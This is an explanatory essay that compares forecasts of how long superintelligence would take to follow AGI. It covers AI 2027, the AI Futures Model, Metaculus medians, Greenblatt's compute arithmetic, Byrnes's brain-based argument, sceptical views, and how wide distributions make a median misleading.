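Estimates of the time from AGI to superintelligence depend on which system is called AGI. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the median steps add up to about nine months from the superhuman coder to ASI, but only two of those months come after the superintelligent AI researcher. Using one or the other as the starting point can change the interval almost fivefold, even with every number in the forecast unchanged.

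Even a small change in the starting milestone can affect the estimate. The automated coder in the AI Futures Model is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. With Lifland's inputs, the chance of ASI within a year of the automated coder is 26%. Counting from the superhuman coder, the chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year is 38%.

Survey forecasts can vary widely with the definition of the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that, in a large survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Many people would call either of these human-level AI, yet the medians are 69 years apart. Part of the gap exists because full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines. Another part may come from wording,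 which can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

These are arrival dates, so they don't show how soon superintelligence would follow. A machine that outperforms people at every task is close to the last milestone before ASI in the AI Futures Model, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Much less progress remains between such a machine and superintelligence than between Metaculus's weak AGI and superintelligence.

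The estimate also depends on the end point. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) concerns a superintelligent "oracle", presumably a system that only has to answer questions. Its median in late October 2025 was 21.2 months, almost a year less than for superintelligent AI in general.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about what people will do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead decided that their future forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus users forecast what will actually happen, including any war, ban or pause, so they could agree with Lifland about the technology and still expect a longer wait.

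### Kokotajlo and Lifland after AI 2027

In December 2025, Lifland used his judgement to raise the model's probability of ASI within one year of the automated coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. His main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those areas take longer to automate than software research, so they matter most in simulations where software progress alone would take many years to reach ASI.

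He also thought a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He believed unknown mistakes in the model were more likely to make the real takeoff slower, but he found the reasons for a faster one stronger.

The adjustment barely changes the chance of a very fast takeoff but lowers the median from more than three years to between one and three.

In the model's median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 forecast each took about 30% less time. The developers attribute most of this difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which they based on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. But the newer model also lets computing power grow, so the multiplier can keep rising after software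 improvements slow down, which makes extremely long takeoffs less likely.

Kokotajlo started from the model with his own inputs, then moved some probability from the slow end of the range to the fast end. His medians for the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher were about a year apart. This interval covers only the first part of the path to ASI, and the difference between the two medians need not equal his median estimate of the time between the milestones.

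AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected dates of two milestones earlier but only slightly changed the expected time between them. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything also moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo did adjust some inputs, which made his forecast takeoff slightly faster.

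In August, the developers began to simulate the training of each leading model explicitly. This added a fixed delay, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. After seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland also made his estimate of how fast research taste improves about a tenth higher, which has the opposite effect of speeding up takeoff.

Halstead adjusted both ends of the range for the interval from the automated coder to top-expert AI. He gave a 25% chance that the interval can't be shorter than six months, because the model might miss some steps in AI research. He also gave equal probability to a cap of two years, five years, ten years or no cap, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. If the cap is independent of everything else, it halves the chance of an interval longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer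 than ten years by three quarters.

### Five years of progress in one

Greenblatt's median estimate is that effective compute would grow a millionfold, or six factors of ten, in the first year after a company fully automates its AI research. The same progress would take five years at what he takes to be the current rate, 1.2 factors of ten a year. He assumes that automation comes in about 2029 and that the company's computing power grows 3.5-fold during that first year.

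He starts by supposing that the company spends a sixth of its computing power on running AI researchers. (In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he guessed a fifth, with another three fifths for experiments and the rest for training.) This would be enough for about 15,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best people and 60 times as fast. He guesses that the company's 3,000 human researchers are worth only 600 of the best, so the AI workforce is effectively 25 times as large. After a discount for duplicated work, labour rises by a factor of

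25^0.55 × 60 ≈ 350

Greenblatt gives labour and computing power equal weight, so research speeds up by the square root of 350, or about 19. He rounds this down to 15. He expects progress to accelerate further at first, then slow down as software approaches its limits, which may be 12 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated system.

Excluding the contribution from growth in computing power, progress is now about 0.66 factors of ten a year and would be about 5.5 in his median year. Averaged over that year, software would therefore improve about eight times as fast as it does now, compared with 15 times at the start. If his separate guesses are consistent, the slowdown must begin before the year ends.

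He is very uncertain, giving a 25% chance of less than 2.5 factors of ten, or about two years of progress, and a 25% chance of more than 12. Twelve factors of ten would take AI to his median estimate of the limit in a single year.

Estimating the time to ASI also requires knowing how much more progress ASI needs. Greenblatt's median case reaches ASI within the year if ASI needs four more factors of ten than full automation does, but not if it needs ten. In the second case, the last four could take much longer because progress is slowing by then. Another forecaster could accept his multiplier and his view of rising difficulty but expect a much longer interval because they think ASI needs more progress.

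By April 2026, according to Redwood Research, he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. This affects when his year of rapid progress might begin, but not how much progress it would contain.

### Thirty person-years or thousands

Byrnes guesses that reaching ASI would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research after a new kind of AI first does something impressive and clearly relevant to AGI. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run could pass both milestones in the same week.

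He bases this on the human brain. Evolution produced one basic design, whose instructions fit in a fairly small genome, and people used it to invent farming, science and rockets without a redesign for each task. He infers that a relatively simple learning algorithm can do all of this, and that language models lack such an algorithm. They became useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this imitation keeps them close to what humans already know.

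A more brain-like system would have to build its understanding almost from scratch, so he expects most of the work to come before it looks useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of research, but going far beyond that took very little more. Developers could also make a brain-like system larger, run it faster and copy it. He argues that anyone defending a slow takeoff has to identify a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it short of ASI through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one.

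Byrnes frames the disagreement with a formula from Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement depends on the effort applied and on "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making AI better. Recalcitrance corresponds roughly to D, and effort to m. Kokotajlo and Lifland get a short interval because their m is large enough to outweigh a very large D. Byrnes gets one because he thinks D is tiny, so his estimate doesn't depend on AIs speeding up the research. He also expects the fixed delay to be small, with training runs of perhaps a couple of weeks.

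He had earlier calculated that the fictional company in *AI 2027* does 1.6 million person-years of research in October 2027, using 330,000 AI researchers at 57 times human speed, and he asked what all that labour could be for. One of the scenario's authors replied that so many parallel researchers might achieve only as much as a team of 100 working 50 times faster than usual, before counting the 57-fold speed of thought. On that assumption, the month is worth about 250 years of the team's work, or 25,000 person-years. The company also has only one month's worth of computing power for experiments.

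The reply estimated that getting from the first importantly useful AI to ASI would take thousands of person-years of work or more. The field already spends hundreds or low thousands of person-years each year, and ASI seems more than one year of current progress away. Byrnes was then suggesting dozens or hundreds of person-years, a scenario the AI 2027 author placed at roughly the 95th percentile for speed.

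Another commenter thought both could be right, because the amount of work depends on who does it. AIs that only speed up today's trial-and-error research might need millions of person-years, while an AI that could find a better approach might need far fewer.

The brain is good evidence that a much more efficient kind of AI is possible, but weaker evidence that little work separates the first impressive version from ASI. AlphaZero could practise without limit because board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which scientific research generally lacks.

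Byrnes's short interval could be very long under someone else's definition of AGI. He thinks AGI, in his sense, is probably 5 to 25 years away. Suppose a company builds a language model in 2030 that others accept as AGI, and the new kind of AI first looks relevant in 2045. Byrnes would count at most two years from 2045 to ASI, while the others would count at least fifteen from 2030.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

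Greenblatt gave his estimate in reply to a researcher who had become more sceptical about rapid self-improvement. The researcher expects that the first AI able to fully replace a human researcher will cost more than the person for the same amount of research. Companies can already choose between hiring people and buying chips, so they would gain little from using chips as researchers at that price. If so, the multiplier doesn't jump when AI reaches the milestone.

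Companies do struggle to hire good people quickly, but the sceptic doubts that this justifies a tenfold larger workforce. A commenter objected that AI usually becomes much cheaper than people once it can do a task. If costs fall quickly after the milestone, the jump might come only a little later. The sceptic is least sure whether AI researchers could work together far better than people in a big organisation do, which would make very large workforces more useful.

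The sceptic also thinks that capability rises slowly with effective compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4 and, in the sceptic's view, wasn't much better. If each tenfold increase brings only an improvement of that size, Greenblatt's median year would bring six of them, which might leave AI well short of ASI. The sceptic and Greenblatt could agree on how much effective compute grows and still disagree about how far that growth would take AI towards ASI.

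The sceptic doesn't estimate the interval in years, but points out that even Moore's Law, with a doubling every 18 months, unfolded over decades. Nesov describes a different way the interval could be long, in which an AGI that learns slowly adds a long delay to every generation.

Genewein and colleagues discuss four pathways from AGI to ASI, several of which could contribute at once: larger versions of AGI, a new AI paradigm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive improvement. They estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. In their calculation, computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to ten.

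At the current growth rate, with no acceleration, the first pathway would lead from AGI to ASI in three years if ASI needs a thousand times as much effective compute as AGI, six years if it needs a million times as much, and nine years if it needs a billion times as much. Getting from AGI to ASI could therefore take a decade even if progress never stops, either because the gap in effective compute is large or because spending slows.

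Genewein and colleagues consider several things that could slow progress, including a shortage of good training data, the much greater computing power that more advanced systems may need, and diminishing returns, which could mean that exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in capability. They think AI could overcome the data shortage by learning from its own interactions with simulations and the real world. They regard sustained acceleration towards infinity as a strong assumption, since growth in finite systems usually levels off, but they say nobody knows when progress in AI research would do so.

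They therefore leave open whether change will be explosive, over months, or slow, over decades. Their strongest claim about acceleration is that nobody can rule it out over the next few years. They also set a low bar for AGI and a high bar for ASI, which makes the distance between the two long.

### What a median leaves out

The Metaculus median is 32.8 months, but the distribution is wide. Users collectively give a 25% chance to less than 9.5 months and another 25% to more than 135 months, or about eleven years. A few months earlier, in July 2025, they gave a 12% chance to more than fifty years.

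The median estimate can fall while the probability of a very long interval rises. In November 2024, the Metaculus question written by the user casens had a median of 42.2 months, with 10.7% of the probability beyond fifty years. By July 2025, the median had dropped to 29.9 months, but the share beyond fifty years had risen to 12.1%. Someone who followed only the median would conclude that users had become more confident of a short interval.

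Such a split can arise from different values of r, the returns to research. In the earlier example with equal stocks of past research, five doublings of software efficiency take 1.2 years when r is 2, 5 years when r is 1 and 16.7 years when r is 0.7. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so a forecaster might reasonably take both extremes seriously.

| | Chance of 1.2 years | Chance of 5 years | Chance of 16.7 years | Median |
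|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 years |
| Split forecast | 45% | 10% | 45% | 5 years |

Both forecasters report a median of 5 years, although the second thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is at least three times shorter or longer. The second median is also unstable, because moving six percentage points of probability from the longest case to the shortest would lower it from 5 years to 1.2.

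The two forecasts call for different plans. The first leaves several years to test AGI and write rules for its successors. Under the second, there is a 45% chance that ASI arrives about fourteen months after AGI, and a 45% chance that it takes more than sixteen years, in which case rules written in a hurry would have to last that long.
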